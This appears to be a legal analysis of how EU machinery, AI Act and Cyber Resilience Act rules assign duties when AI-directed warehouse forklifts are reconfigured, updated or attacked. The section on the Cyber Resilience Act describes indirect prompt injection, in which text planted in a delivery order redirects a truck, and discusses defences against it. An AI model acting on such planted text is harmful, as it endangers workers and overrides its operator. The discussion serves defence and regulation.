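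In Change E, the agent vendor replaced the model overnight. Article 18 applies to any person or firm that carries out a substantial modification, so the vendor could become the manufacturer even though it has never sold a truck. Much depends on whether the builder foresaw the change. It did if its risk assessment covered replacement models and set the tests that each must pass. A general clause allowing the vendor to send updates is weaker evidence, because the builder may not have expected an update that changes how the trucks take corners.

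If the builder did not foresee the update, the vendor could become the manufacturer. A truck that corners faster with its load raised may tip over, and may need a new limit on cornering speed. Because that limit would be an additional measure to ensure stability, the vendor could become the manufacturer of every truck that received the update, even though the worker was hit by a truck that stopped too late, not one that tipped over. If the trucks remain stable and the existing detector is still adequate, nobody becomes the manufacturer, and a vendor that supplies only a planner still has no duties under the Regulation.

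| Condition | Change A: higher speed within the range | Change B: slow zone switched off | Change E: remote model update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital change after sale | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Builder did not provide for it | No | Yes | Depends on the builder's plans for updates |
| New hazard or greater risk | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| Requires a new device tied to the safety controls, or stability measures | Makes no difference | Only if barriers and the existing detector are not enough | Possibly, if the trucks may tip |
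| Who becomes a manufacturer | Nobody | Often nobody, otherwise the operator | Nobody, or the agent vendor |

The definition does not always match how dangerous a change is. Suppose the builder wrongly left the top speed unlocked and the operator raises it from 1.5 to 2.5 metres per second. With the same braking figures as before, the truck needs about 4.4 metres to stop. Its detector triggers the brake at 3 metres, so the truck hits a person standing in the aisle at about 1.7 metres per second.

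If the detector has a range of 5 metres, the truck only needs a longer trigger distance and no new device, so the operator is not the manufacturer, even if nobody ever adjusts the distance. If the range is 4 metres or less, the truck needs another detector connected to the brake, and the operator is the manufacturer. The danger to the person in the aisle is the same in both cases, but the operator's legal position depends on how much spare range the builder happened to include.

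### What the 2021 proposal would have covered

The Commission's original wording, which did not mention guards or stability, would have covered both versions of that truck. EU Monitor's *Legal provisions of COM(2021)202* (2023) reproduces the 2021 proposal, which defined a substantial modification as a physical or digital change after sale that the manufacturer had not foreseen and that might affect the machine's compliance with the essential health and safety requirements.

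Under that test, an operator that switched off a mandatory slow zone would almost certainly have become the manufacturer. So would a vendor that sent an unforeseen update affecting how the trucks move near people. The lawmakers narrowed the definition to exclude every change that increases a risk without requiring one of the listed kinds of protection.

They also changed who bears the uncertainty. "May be affected" includes cases where nobody yet knows the effect. These are common with trained models, because a firm often cannot tell what a new instruction or version will do until it tests it. The proposal would therefore have given firms a strong reason to test before making a change. Under the final text, a firm can more easily make the change and wait, since an authority would have to show that the change required a new device or a stability measure.

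Still, there is a good argument for the narrower wording. Warehouses adjust their settings every week, and an operator that had to produce new documentation whenever compliance was in doubt would probably stop adjusting them, even when an adjustment would make the trucks safer.

The broader test still applies to importers and distributors. Under Article 17, they count as manufacturers if they modify a product already on the market in a way that might affect its compliance. A dealer that switches off the slow zone before delivering the trucks is therefore at much greater risk of becoming the manufacturer than a customer that switches it off after delivery. A cautious dealer will refuse to make the change and show the customer how to do it instead.

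### Building a machine without buying one

Under Article 3(18)(b), an operator also becomes a manufacturer if it builds a machine and puts it into service for its own use. This rule does not require increased risk or new guards, so a firm that builds a harmless machine has all of a manufacturer's duties, while a firm that makes an existing machine more dangerous by changing its settings may have none.

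Suppose the warehouse buys a robot arm to pack boxes and connects it to a general-purpose agent, one that can attempt almost any task it is given. Whether the warehouse becomes the manufacturer depends first on what the seller supplied. Many arms are sold without a gripper or a particular job. If such an arm cannot perform a specific application by itself and is intended only to be built into something else, it is "partly completed machinery". It comes with assembly instructions and a declaration of incorporation, which does not declare the finished machine safe. By adding the gripper, the stand and the agent, the warehouse completes the machine and becomes its manufacturer, however well it has fenced the arm in.

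The warehouse would have a weak argument if it claimed that the arm never became machinery because a general-purpose agent has no specific application. The warehouse uses the arm for packing, and if the argument were accepted, a firm could avoid the law by not specifying its machine's purpose.

The position is different if the seller supplied a complete packing machine. Under Article 3(1)(f), an arm that lacks only the software for the application its manufacturer foresaw already counts as machinery, so loading that software does not make the warehouse a manufacturer. The seller probably did not foresee a general-purpose agent, so a warehouse that connects one has to check whether the change meets the conditions for a substantial modification. If the arm stands in a closed cage whose door cuts the power, the cage may already protect people from anything the agent can do with it. If the arm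 stands on an open bench and its safety depended on slow, fixed movements, the agent may make it necessary to add a scanner that stops the arm, which would make the warehouse the manufacturer.

Joining machines together can also create a new machine. Under Article 3(1)(d), machines form a single assembly if they are arranged and controlled to function as an integral whole for a common end. The firm that joins them in this way is the manufacturer of the assembly, even if each machine already has its own CE marking. If the warehouse hires an integrator that sells the assembly under its own name, the integrator is the manufacturer, but if the warehouse's own staff do the work, the warehouse is.

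Agents make it easy for an operator to create an assembly by accident. Joining a conveyor to a packing arm used to involve cables, shared emergency stops and a contractor who knew the rules. With a general-purpose agent, an employee can connect the arm, the conveyor and the forklifts as tools in an afternoon and write an instruction to keep the packing line full. Machines that only receive orders from the same stock system and otherwise work independently probably remain separate. But if the agent times the forklifts' arrivals to the arm's movements, so that a fault in one endangers people near the other, the machines look much more like an integral whole. The warehouse may then be the manufacturer of a new machine that nobody has assessed.

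### What the employer still owes

An employer has the same duties under workplace law whoever the manufacturer is. Under the Work Equipment Directive of 2009, the employer must choose equipment suited to the work and the site's particular hazards, minimise any risk it cannot remove, and maintain the equipment throughout its working life so that it continues to meet the rules that apply to it. For moving equipment, an annex requires the employer to set traffic rules and keep workers on foot out of the area where self-propelled machines operate. If the work can only be done with people present, the employer must take measures to prevent the machines from injuring them.

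These duties cover much of what the definition of substantial modification leaves out. In Change B, the operator switched off the measure that protected people on foot, and unless it replaced that measure with an equally good one, it very probably broke the law. In Change A, the speed was within the range the builder had judged safe in general, but the employer must still consider whether it is safe in this building, during a backlog, with temporary workers who don't know the aisles. A separate 1991 directive makes the warehouse responsible for these workers' working conditions during their assignment, without releasing the agency that sent them from its own responsibility.

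The Work Equipment Directive also requires a competent person to inspect equipment that can deteriorate dangerously, both periodically and after exceptional events such as modification work or accidents. The employer must record the results. The lawmakers had wear and damage in mind, so an employer could argue that changing a speed setting does not count as modification work. The employer must also tell workers about changes that affect equipment near where they work, even if they don't use it.

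Some of the gap remains, because an employer's inspection need not include the full assessment that a manufacturer must carry out, and no notified body takes part. The directive protects workers, so a visiting customer has to rely on other law. It also does not bind the agent vendor. In Change E, the employer has a duty to keep the trucks safe but may not learn that they have a new model until they start to corner differently. Only a contract term requiring the vendor to announce updates in advance, or to let the employer postpone them, would give the employer the information it needs to meet that duty.

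### How firms are likely to respond

Builders have a reason to permit few configurations. If an operator uses a configuration that is not on the builder's list, the builder has not provided for it, which meets one of the conditions for making the operator a manufacturer. This alone does not make the operator the manufacturer, because the change must also require new protection. A short list may help the builder more in a dispute, where the builder can point out that the operator ignored the instructions.

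The rules on foreseeable misuse restrict this strategy. Article 8 requires a machine to be safe in its intended use and under other conditions that can reasonably be foreseen. If the manual permits 1.5 metres per second but the builder's service records show that most customers run their trucks at 1.8, the builder has to design for 1.8. It can lock the speed at 1.5 or fit a detector that works at 1.8. A long list of prohibitions that the builder knows its customers ignore gives it little protection. The list may also make the trucks more dangerous, because operators that ignore the prohibitions do so without the builder's advice.

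Operators have reasons to avoid some useful changes. Adding a better person detector to a truck is not a substantial modification if it creates no hazard and increases no risk. But the operator has to assess the change to be sure of this, since a truck that brakes more often may throw its load. An operator that leaves the truck alone avoids the cost of the assessment and the question of whether it has become the manufacturer.

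Other operators will make the change and write nothing down. A memo noting that the faster trucks need a second scanner comes close to an admission that the warehouse has become their manufacturer. If the firm never makes the assessment, an authority would have to prove the point from other evidence. But after an accident, the operator could not show that it had stayed within the permitted range or considered the risk, and workplace inspectors and the injured worker's lawyer would notice. The truck's five-year log offers some check, although it may not record a changed instruction to the agent.

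An operator that raises the speed by a tenth of a metre per second every month may also never make a single change that requires a new scanner. The definition refers to "a modification" and has no rule for adding changes together. An authority would probably treat a planned series as one change, but changes made by three successive managers over two years would be harder to combine.

Vendors might require somebody at the warehouse to press "install" before each update. This is good practice if the warehouse manager receives the test results and can refuse the update. If the button only delays the trucks until somebody presses it, it mainly lets the vendor argue that the operator carried out the modification.

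The definition also helpfully gives builders a reason to fit detectors with plenty of spare range, since they can advertise that this makes their customers less likely to become manufacturers. The spare range is useful only if someone adjusts the detector when the speed goes up, so it would be better for the builder to make the trigger distance rise automatically with the speed.

### The planned European Product Act

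Several EU laws define "substantial modification" differently. *The Download* (2024), by the digital industry trade association DIGITALEUROPE, lists the Machinery Regulation, the AI Act, the Cyber Resilience Act and the General Product Safety Regulation among them. A firm that changes an AI-directed truck may therefore be the manufacturer under one law and only a user under another.

The Commission plans a European Product Act that would revise the general framework behind these laws and the rules on standards and market surveillance. In *A new legislative framework for products* (2025), a resolution passed by 505 votes to 62, the European Parliament asked for a single clear definition of substantial modification that would distinguish it from routine repair, and for a standard procedure to decide whether a change is substantial. It was mainly concerned that firms that repair or refurbish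 products might wrongly be classified as manufacturers. It also noted that software updates and artificial intelligence can alter a product's essential characteristics after sale, and wanted conformity assessment to take account of this.

The European Commission agreed that the present line is often unclear and promised to address it. Its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution* (2026) contains no draft definition, but under the criterion it describes, a product should count as new if somebody changes its original performance, purpose or type in a way that the initial risk assessment did not foresee. The robot arm with a general-purpose agent would probably be a new product, whether or not it needs a new scanner, because its purpose has changed. The unlocked top speed would probably count as a change in performance. It is doubtful that switching off a slow zone would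 count, because the truck does the same work at speeds it could already reach. The criterion would in some cases cover more changes than Article 3(16), but it still does not test whether a change makes the machine dangerous.

It is also unclear how much a modifier would have to reassess. *European product act*, Ashton's briefing for members of the European Parliament, says the existing framework concentrates on when a product first reaches the market, whereas reuse and repair may mean assessing compliance again later. The briefing also reports a proposal from the Environmental Coalition on Standards that a used product should keep the presumption of conformity that came with its CE marking, and that any assessment should examine only the refurbishment. A similar rule for machines would help operators that lack the builder's documentation, since they would have to justify only their own changes.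 It would suit an AI agent less well, because a new model can affect how every other part of the truck behaves, and assessing the model alone would miss the combinations that cause accidents.

The Commission expected to adopt its proposals in the third quarter of 2026. On 10 September, Euronews' *EU Commission eyes import overhaul to crack down on illegal products* (2026) reported a draft law, probably part of this package, with liability for online marketplaces, a new fee for market surveillance and centralised enforcement. These measures target unsafe imports, and modification seems to be a minor part of the political debate. A new general definition might not apply to forklifts immediately. Lawmakers have so far copied the framework's model provisions into each sector's legislation, so unless the new Act applies directly to machines, they would also have to amend Article 3(16).

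## The AI Act after the 2026 change for machinery

The Machinery Regulation places almost no duties on businesses that only use a machine. The AI Act does list duties for such businesses, the first of which is to follow the instructions. In July 2026, before any of those duties applied, EU lawmakers took machinery out of that part of the Act.

### How the Act divides the duties

An AI system can be "high-risk" because of the product it belongs to or because of how people use it. Under Article 6(1), a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by one of the EU laws in the Act's Annex I, or a safety component of such a product, and the product must undergo a third-party conformity assessment. Under Article 6(2), a system is high-risk if it has a sensitive use on a separate list, such as evaluating staff performance.

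Most of the duties fall on the provider, the firm that develops the system, or has it developed, and supplies it under its own name. The provider must manage the system's risks, use suitable training and test data, write the technical documentation and the instructions, and make the system accurate, robust and secure. It must design the system so that it logs events and people can oversee it. It must also run a quality management system, monitor the AI system after sale and report serious incidents.

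The operator's list is shorter. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 26*, part of the Commission's online copy of the law, a business that uses a high-risk system must:

- use it in accordance with the instructions;
- assign its oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support;
- ensure that any input data it controls is relevant and sufficiently representative;
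- monitor the system and, if following the instructions may still create a risk, stop using it and tell the provider or distributor and the authority;
- report serious incidents immediately, to the provider first;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months;
- tell workers and their representatives before it uses the system at the workplace.

Under Article 25, an operator or any other firm becomes the provider of a high-risk AI system if it puts its own name on one, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of another AI system so that the system becomes high-risk. The AI Act defines substantial modification more widely than the Machinery Regulation does. It covers a change that the provider's original conformity assessment did not foresee and that affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, even if the change doesn't require a new guard or scanner.

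The original provider then stops being the provider of that system but must help the new provider. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 25*, it must supply sufficient technical documentation, disclose known limitations and failure modes, and give access for testing. These duties do not apply if the original provider has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. Most vendors of general-purpose agents will probably include this statement because it is easy to add.

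Article 25 also requires a written agreement between the provider of a high-risk system and the suppliers of its models, tools and components. The agreement must specify the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model. This rule would have helped a truck builder that is responsible for an agent it cannot examine.

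### What changed in July 2026

The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, entered into force on 27 July. It moved the Machinery Regulation from Section A of the AI Act's Annex I to Section B. The Act's high-risk rules apply directly to AI in Section A products, alongside the product law. Under the Act, high-risk AI in Section B products is subject to little more than the classification rule in Article 6(1), a new article on real-world testing and the final provisions. Articles 25 and 26 do not apply to it.

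The European Commission's original proposal promised only guidelines on how the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation fit together. According to KAN's *Digital Omnibus on AI*, the machinery amendment came at short notice and remained contentious for a long time.

In place of the direct rules, the Commission must add AI requirements to Annex III of the Machinery Regulation by delegated act, a measure it adopts under a power granted by the lawmakers. Either Parliament or the Council can block such an act. The new requirements must apply by 2 August 2028.

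The new requirements, on matters such as training data, will cover only systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1). The dispute about frozen models therefore affects whether these requirements apply, as well as the choice of assessor. They will apply to a person detector that keeps learning, but on the narrow reading of "self-evolving", a frozen detector that a truck maker develops for its own trucks is not high-risk and will be exempt.

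The route-planning agent will usually fall outside the high-risk rules too. To be covered, it must be a safety component and the truck must require third-party assessment, which an ordinary forklift does not. Under the amended AI Act, a system used solely for non-safety aspects of efficiency or automation is not a safety component, but a system whose failure would endanger people is. A planner that could drive a truck into somebody if it malfunctioned therefore seems to be a safety component, unless a limiter beneath it makes the malfunction harmless. If the truck has a learning detector, it is less certain whether the truck meets the assessment condition, because a notified body then examines only the detector.

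### Whether the delegated act can restore the operator's duties

The wording of the Commission's new power suggests that the Commission cannot use it to add the operator duties in Article 26 of the AI Act. Article 8 of the Machinery Regulation now requires the Commission to amend Annex III "by adding health and safety requirements" for high-risk AI systems. These must reflect the AI Act's requirements for the systems themselves and four further articles, on quality management, the provider's logs, monitoring after sale and incident reports, all of which bind the provider. Article 26 is not on the list, even though it is in the same section of the AI Act as two of those four articles.

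The new rules will go in Annex III, which also suggests that they will bind manufacturers rather than the businesses that use machines. The annex sets requirements for machines, and a manufacturer breaks the law if it sells one that doesn't meet them. It affects users only through the machine's design and instructions. In addition, a delegated act can amend only "non-essential elements" of a law, as the recitals of the 2026 regulation acknowledge. Extending a product law to every business that uses a machine would be a political choice, and a court would probably not regard it as non-essential.

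The Commission must ensure a level of protection consistent with the AI Act, but that clause governs how strict the new requirements must be, not whom they bind. Every organisational duty on the list belongs to the firm that sells the system. It can still be argued that the requirements could also bind operators, because the operator's duties are part of the AI Act's protection. The list also includes a quality management system, which is not a feature of a machine, so the lawmakers evidently expect Annex III to hold more than design rules.

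The better reading is therefore that the Article 26 duties do not apply to AI safety components in machinery. The Commission can require the builder to make some of those duties easier to carry out, and workplace law covers others.

| Operator's duty in Article 26 | What the delegated act could require of the builder | What the operator still owes as an employer |
|---|---|---|
| Follow the instructions | Clear instructions, and a design that blocks dangerous settings | Keep the equipment safe for workers |
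| Assign competent people to oversee the system | Controls that let a person understand and stop it | Train the workers who use it |
| Check the input data it controls | A description of the data the system needs | Nothing specific |
| Monitor the system, warn the provider, stop use | Monitoring by the builder after sale | Keep the equipment safe, but no duty to warn the builder |
| Report serious incidents | Reports of incidents the builder learns about | Report accidents under national rules |
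| Keep logs for six months | Automatic logs, and storage of those the builder controls | Nothing specific |
| Tell workers beforehand | Nothing | Inform workers about equipment near them |

Article 25 is also missing from the Commission's list, so the agent vendor will not have to sign a written agreement with the truck's builder. The 2026 regulation specified what the original provider must hand over under Article 25 and added fines for breaches, but these changes do not apply to machinery. The delegated act could require the builder to have a procedure for getting information from its suppliers, but it could not require a vendor to answer. A small builder that buys from a large AI company may have little power to insist.

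The exemption covers only systems that are high-risk because they are part of a machine, so the operator can still have Article 26 duties if its agent is put to a use on the list of sensitive uses. Suppose the warehouse's agent also allocates picking work according to how fast each person has worked. Allocating tasks on the basis of individual behaviour is on the list, so from 2 December 2027 the operator would have to follow the agent's instructions, oversee it and keep its logs. If the slow zone were one of that agent's settings, switching it off would breach Article 26, even though the agent would be high-risk only because it allocates work this way.

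Article 4 of the AI Act requires providers and deployers to support their staff's understanding of AI. Read literally, the exemption oddly removes that duty for a high-risk person detector but leaves it in place for an ordinary route planner.

### The slow zone under the old and new arrangements

In Change B, the operator switched off a mandatory slow zone around the packing benches. Suppose the person detector is a learning system, and therefore high-risk, and its instructions require the zone because the detector often misses people there when the machine runs at full speed.

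If machinery had stayed in Section A, the operator would have breached Article 26 by ignoring the instructions, regardless of whether a truck hit anyone, how much spare range the detector had, or whether the trucks needed another scanner. The operator might also have become the provider, because switching off the zone affected how safely the system worked. But the operator could have argued that the zone was part of the truck's conventional control software, so it had not modified an AI system.

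Neither article applies now, and the operator is responsible mainly as an employer, unless the change makes it the manufacturer under the Machinery Regulation. For the injured temporary worker, workplace law covers much of what those articles covered.

The bigger loss is the information that builders would have received from their customers. Suppose forty warehouses switch off the trucks' safety zone because it slows packing too much. Under Article 26, a warehouse that had a serious accident would have had to tell the provider immediately. Under the new arrangement, the builder must monitor its trucks after sale, but EU product law doesn't require its customers to tell it anything. It will learn about the problem only if the trucks send back their settings or the sales contract requires customers to report. Until then, it may keep selling trucks with a safeguard that customers routinely switch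 off.

In a case like this one, a strict delegated act could still protect people better than Article 26 would have. A lock prevents the night shift from switching off the zone, whereas a fine comes later, if an authority finds out. Locks help less where only the operator has the necessary knowledge. If the warehouse moves its benches and nobody redraws the zone, the trucks will slow down in the wrong place even with every setting locked. Article 26's duties to oversee and monitor the system were meant for this kind of mistake.

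### Double assessment or missing safeguards

Industry wanted the change because it expected manufacturers to face two sets of rules for the same machine. In *AI omnibus* (2026), the trade association DIGITALEUROPE welcomed the end of "double conformity assessment" and estimated that a typical small or medium-sized firm would save up to €600,000 in duplicated compliance costs in the first year. It based the figure on a March 2025 study of AI standards by Kilian, Jäck and Ebel for the German AI Association and the General Catalyst Institute.

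The figure is an upper limit from a party to the debate, and the phrase "double assessment" overstates the problem. Under Article 43 of the AI Act, a Section A manufacturer follows the assessment procedure in its own product law, which then also covers the AI requirements. The Act also lets firms combine their risk management and quality systems. There would still have been duplication, such as two sets of standards and documents. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), from a French occupational safety organisation, describes one manufacturer having to assess a safety component under one law and the complete machine under the other. But the delegated act must reflect the same requirements. Testing a detector on suitable data will cost about as much under the Machinery Regulation as under the AI Act, so firms can save the full amount only if the new rules turn out weaker.

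Ståhl and Romani, who argue the European Trade Union Confederation's case, object that the change leaves AI safeguards unsettled for two years. They rightly say that the AI Act already contained ways to avoid duplication. Their claim that the Machinery Regulation has no obligations equivalent to the Act's is too broad, because the regulation has its own rules on self-evolving systems, although it has no comparable rules on training data, bias or quality management.

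The 2026 regulation also postponed the high-risk rules for products that stayed in Section A, from August 2027 to 2 August 2028, the date by which the delegated act must apply. The move to Section B therefore did not cause the two-year gap, because a machine would have had no binding high-risk rules before then in either section.

The unions have a stronger point about what happens if the Commission is late. The rules for Section A products will start on the set date without any further decision, but those for machinery need an act that the Commission has yet to write and that Parliament or the Council may reject. In the meantime, the AI Act's own rules will not apply to machinery. Ståhl and Romani want a timetable with milestones well before the deadline. They also worry that a narrower definition of "safety component" could exclude AI-supported braking. The adopted definition should prevent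 that, because such a brake is meant to protect people and its failure would endanger them.

### What builders can rely on until 2028

From 20 January 2027, builders must meet the existing requirements of Annex III, whatever happens to the delegated act. Until AI standards exist under the Machinery Regulation, the 2026 regulation treats a high-risk system as meeting the AI requirements of Annex III if it complies with the AI Act's harmonised standards, or with common specifications that the Commission adopts in their place.

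So far this is of little use. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management. That standard covers how a provider runs its organisation, so meeting it would not show that a detector finds people reliably. Ståhl and Romani also point out that a standard can show how to meet a legal requirement but cannot create one. A builder that follows a future AI Act standard on training data before the delegated act applies will therefore be meeting a requirement that Annex III does not yet contain.

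Older machinery standards won't fill the gap. The European Commission told its machinery experts in April that it was reviewing about 670 of them and would list them with restrictions where they do not cover new requirements such as AI safety. A firm with a valid certificate under the old Machinery Directive can take an easier route and get a supplementary certificate, for which a notified body examines only AI safety, cybersecurity or both.

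Everyone else must rely on their own risk assessment. In May, Ahmadi and Haas (2026), of the law firm Taylor Wessing, advised manufacturers to base that assessment on current technical standards and, to limit their liability, to also consider the state of science and technology. For a forklift builder, this probably means testing the detector on people in the clothing, light and postures found in warehouses, and keeping the results.

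### Agents built on a general-purpose model

Many agent vendors build on another company's general-purpose model, such as a large language model, instead of training their own. The AI Act covers the providers of these models in a separate chapter. The machinery exemption does not affect that chapter because the exemption concerns AI systems, not models.

*General-purpose AI models*, by the law firm CMS, explains that a model provider must give firms that build AI systems on its model enough information about the model's capabilities and limitations. The European Commission has been able to fine model providers that breach their duties since 2 August 2026, according to its *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Providers of models that reached the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

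An agent vendor therefore has a legal basis for asking the model's provider about the model's weaknesses. But that information describes the model in general. The provider has probably never tested whether the model keeps forklifts away from packing benches, so the vendor has to test that itself. The provider must inform the vendor, but because Article 25 does not apply, the vendor need not pass anything on to the truck's builder, which gets only what its contract provides.

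The vendor takes on a model provider's duties only if it significantly modifies the model, and those duties cover only the modification. Writing instructions for the model and connecting it to a fleet of trucks should not count as such a modification. The Commission supervises the model, while national authorities supervise AI systems in machinery, even when one company has made both the model and the agent.

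The Commission has promised guidelines on responsibility along the AI value chain and on substantial modification, and the 2026 regulation added the operator's duties in Article 26 to its task. *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, described the guidelines in June as still in development. The Commission does not appear to have published them by early December. Its guidelines on transparency appeared in the Official Journal on 12 November, according to InfoEUROPA's *Transparencia sistemas de IA en Europa* (2026).

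For machinery, even finished guidelines on Article 25 would be only a model to copy, though copying them could still be useful. Schnurr suggests in *Rules for high-risk AI systems under the AI Act* that voluntary contract terms from the AI Office, the Commission department that oversees the Act, could make information sharing common practice. Without waiting for those terms, a truck builder can write the duties from Article 25 into its contract with the agent vendor, including disclosure of known failure modes and access for testing. It can also ask its customers to report accidents and disabled safeguards.

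## The Cyber Resilience Act and attacks on a configured agent

In Change C, an attacker redirects a truck by planting text in an order from a system the warehouse connected. Two sets of EU security rules affect who should have prevented this. The Cyber Resilience Act covers connected products in general, and most of its duties start on 11 December 2027. Section 1.1.9 of Annex III to the Machinery Regulation covers connections to machines and applies from 20 January 2027.

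### How planted text redirects an agent

Before each step, the software around the model combines the vendor's fixed instructions, the operator's instructions and whatever the connected tools have returned, such as the day's orders, into one sequence of text. The model then chooses a truck and a destination. Markers in the text show where each part came from, and vendors train their models to give the operator's instructions priority over the contents of a document. But that priority is a learned tendency that sometimes fails. If the delivery notes in an order contain a sentence that looks like a message from the warehouse, the model may act on it. Security researchers call this indirect prompt injection.

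Web programmers have long dealt with a similar attack, in which somebody types a database command into an online form. They can stop it reliably by sending the website's own command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so that the database never treats the text as a command. Language models have no equivalent separation, so a vendor can make redirection rarer but can't rule it out.

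The vendor could have blocked the agent from moving trucks based on outside text. The operator could have used ordinary software to extract the product number, quantity and bay from each order, so that no free text reached the model. The builder could have designed the truck to block the trip. Responsibility is hard to divide because the vendor made the agent susceptible to attack without knowing which systems its customers would connect, and the operator who connected the order system could not measure how susceptible the agent was. The operator probably bought the agent to process orders, so connecting an order system was not careless in itself.

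### Which agents the Act covers

The Cyber Resilience Act, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2024/2847* (2024), applies to "products with digital elements", meaning hardware and software that a firm supplies commercially in the Union and that can foreseeably connect to a device or network. The manufacturer must assess the product's cybersecurity risks, meet a list of essential requirements and handle vulnerabilities after sale. The Act covers both a connected forklift and an agent that the customer installs on its own server.

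The Commission's final guidance on the Act, published on 27 July 2026, does not bind courts. According to Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), software that runs remotely and that the customer only accesses is usually outside the Act.

A hosted model can still be part of a product if it counts as "remote data processing". The processing must take place at a distance, which normally means outside the customer's own environment. The product's manufacturer must have developed the software or had it developed under the manufacturer's responsibility. The product must also be unable to perform one of its functions without the processing. A truck that cannot plan a route without a model in a distant data centre meets the last condition, so whether the model is part of the truck usually depends on who developed the model.

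Recital 12 excludes cloud services designed outside the responsibility of the product's manufacturer. In *Towards clear guidance for remote data processing under the CRA* (2025), DIGITALEUROPE had argued that a general-purpose cloud service should be excluded unless its provider developed it specifically for the product. According to a summary of the final guidance by the risk consultancy Thomas Murray (2026), a remote service that is not part of the product may be an external dependency or a third-party component that the manufacturer has to check.

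| Arrangement | Is the hosted model part of a product? | Who has duties under the Act |
|---|---|---|
| Builder develops and hosts its own planner | Yes, part of the truck | Builder, for the model and the truck |
| Builder has the vendor write a planner under the builder's responsibility | Yes, part of the truck | Builder, for the model and the truck |
| Builder connects the truck to the vendor's standard hosted agent | Probably not | Builder, which must check the agent |
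| Vendor sells on-site software that depends on its own hosted model | Yes, part of the vendor's software | Vendor |
| Vendor's on-site software depends on another company's general-purpose model | Probably not | Vendor, which must check the model |
| Operator only accesses a hosted agent remotely | Usually not | Nobody, for the agent |

In Change C, the weakness is in the model. If the vendor built its agent on another company's model, the model is probably the only part of the system whose developer has no duties under the Act.

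The starting date also works differently for trucks and software. Like the Machinery Regulation, the Act applies to each truck separately, so one first sold in 2028 must comply even if the builder designed it years earlier. A vendor places each version of downloadable software on the market only once, when it first offers that version, according to IBF Solutions' *Cyber Resilience Act*. So it seems that a vendor could release a version in November 2027 and keep licensing it for years without meeting the main requirements, until it substantially modified the software. A builder that supplies the same software as part of a truck can't rely on the software's earlier date, because the truck's own date counts.

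### Whether susceptibility is a vulnerability

The Act defines a vulnerability as a "weakness, susceptibility or flaw" that a cyber threat can exploit, and an agent's tendency to act on text planted by an attacker fits that description. Products must not have known exploitable vulnerabilities when they reach the market. Since vendors know that language models have this weakness, a literal reading would ban every agent that processes text from strangers.

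The requirement is less strict than that, because it applies on the basis of the manufacturer's risk assessment. The European Commission's *FAQs on the Cyber Resilience Act* (2025), a staff document that does not state the Commission's official position, say that a vulnerability is exploitable only if an attacker could use it under practical conditions. This depends partly on whether other controls prevent the attack. If planted text can make the agent propose a trip through the canteen, but the truck's own software always refuses such trips, the builder can argue that the weakness is not exploitable in that way. Hard limits beneath the agent therefore help the builder under this Act as well as under the Machinery Regulation.

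A builder without such limits cannot just accept the risk. According to Orrick, the guidance measures risk against a legal threshold, not the builder's own tolerance or costs. If the available measures are not enough, the manufacturer may have to change the product's design, functions or intended purpose. For an agent, this could mean selling a version that cannot process free text from outside.

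Many vendors will prefer to tell customers to connect only trusted sources. Recital 55 gives this some support, since a manufacturer that cannot apply a particular requirement may address the risk by limiting the product to trusted environments or by informing users. That could work for an agent that uses only one firm's internal data. The argument is weak for an agent that the vendor advertises as handling incoming orders, because the manufacturer must also consider reasonably foreseeable use. A supplier that the warehouse rightly trusts can also pass on an attacker's text without noticing.

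### What the builder must check

Under the Act, a builder that integrates someone else's component must exercise due diligence so that the component does not compromise the security of the whole product. How thorough the check must be depends on the risk. The European Commission lists possible steps, including checking for a CE marking, reviewing past security updates, searching public vulnerability databases, running attack tests and isolating critical components.

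Some of these steps help little with an agent. A vulnerability database records specific flaws in specific versions, such as a missing password check, and an agent with no entries there may still act on planted text. The CE marking shows only that the vendor has declared its own product compliant. The most useful steps are to attack the agent with planted text before selling the truck, and to isolate it so that a successful attack does little harm.

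After the sale, the builder must still handle vulnerabilities in the entire truck, including its components. If the vendor is also a manufacturer under the Act, the builder can rely on the vendor's fixes. If the vendor isn't a manufacturer under the Act and doesn't help, the builder has to disable the affected function, replace the component or find its own fix. The builder can't retrain another company's model, so it will probably have to disable the order connection or change vendors.

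None of this covers the order system. The builder did not integrate it into the truck, and the operator, which connected it, is not a manufacturer. The builder must consider such connections in its risk assessment if they are foreseeable, but under the Act nobody has to check this supplier's system before the warehouse connects it.

### Default settings

Manufacturers must supply products with a secure default configuration. A cautious vendor would deliver the agent with outside connections switched off and require a person to approve any trip that depends on text from a new source.

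The vendor is responsible for the configuration it delivers, but it still has to consider what customers do next. According to the Commission's FAQs, if the design lets customers weaken the product's security, the manufacturer should include that possibility in its risk assessment, take measures against it and warn of any significant risk. The vendor is therefore still partly responsible for an order connection that the operator can switch on from a menu, while the operator is responsible for deciding to use it.

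A manufacturer and a business customer may agree on a less secure default for a "tailor-made" product. The product must suit a particular purpose of that customer, and both firms must explicitly agree to different contract terms. The exception covers only the requirement for a secure default configuration and the duty to provide free security updates. The FAQs exclude products with minor customisation, as well as platforms that are essentially the same for everyone, even if customers adapt them through plug-ins or programming interfaces. Most warehouse agents are platforms of this kind. A vendor could not use the exception merely because each warehouse has its own map and instructions, but it might if it wrote an agent for one customer's closed network.

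Customers must also be able to reset the product to its original state. This could be dangerous for a forklift fleet whose original state has no slow zones, because a manager who resets the agent to remove a suspicious connection would also remove the slow zone around the packing benches. The builder should store the site's safety settings separately from the agent's connections, so that staff can reset the connections without erasing the safety settings.

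### Updates and the support period

The manufacturer must handle vulnerabilities throughout a support period of at least five years, or for the expected period of use if that is shorter. IBF Solutions points out that industrial machines often run for ten, fifteen or twenty years. If a truck sold in 2028 is likely to run until 2040, its support period should probably be much longer than five years.

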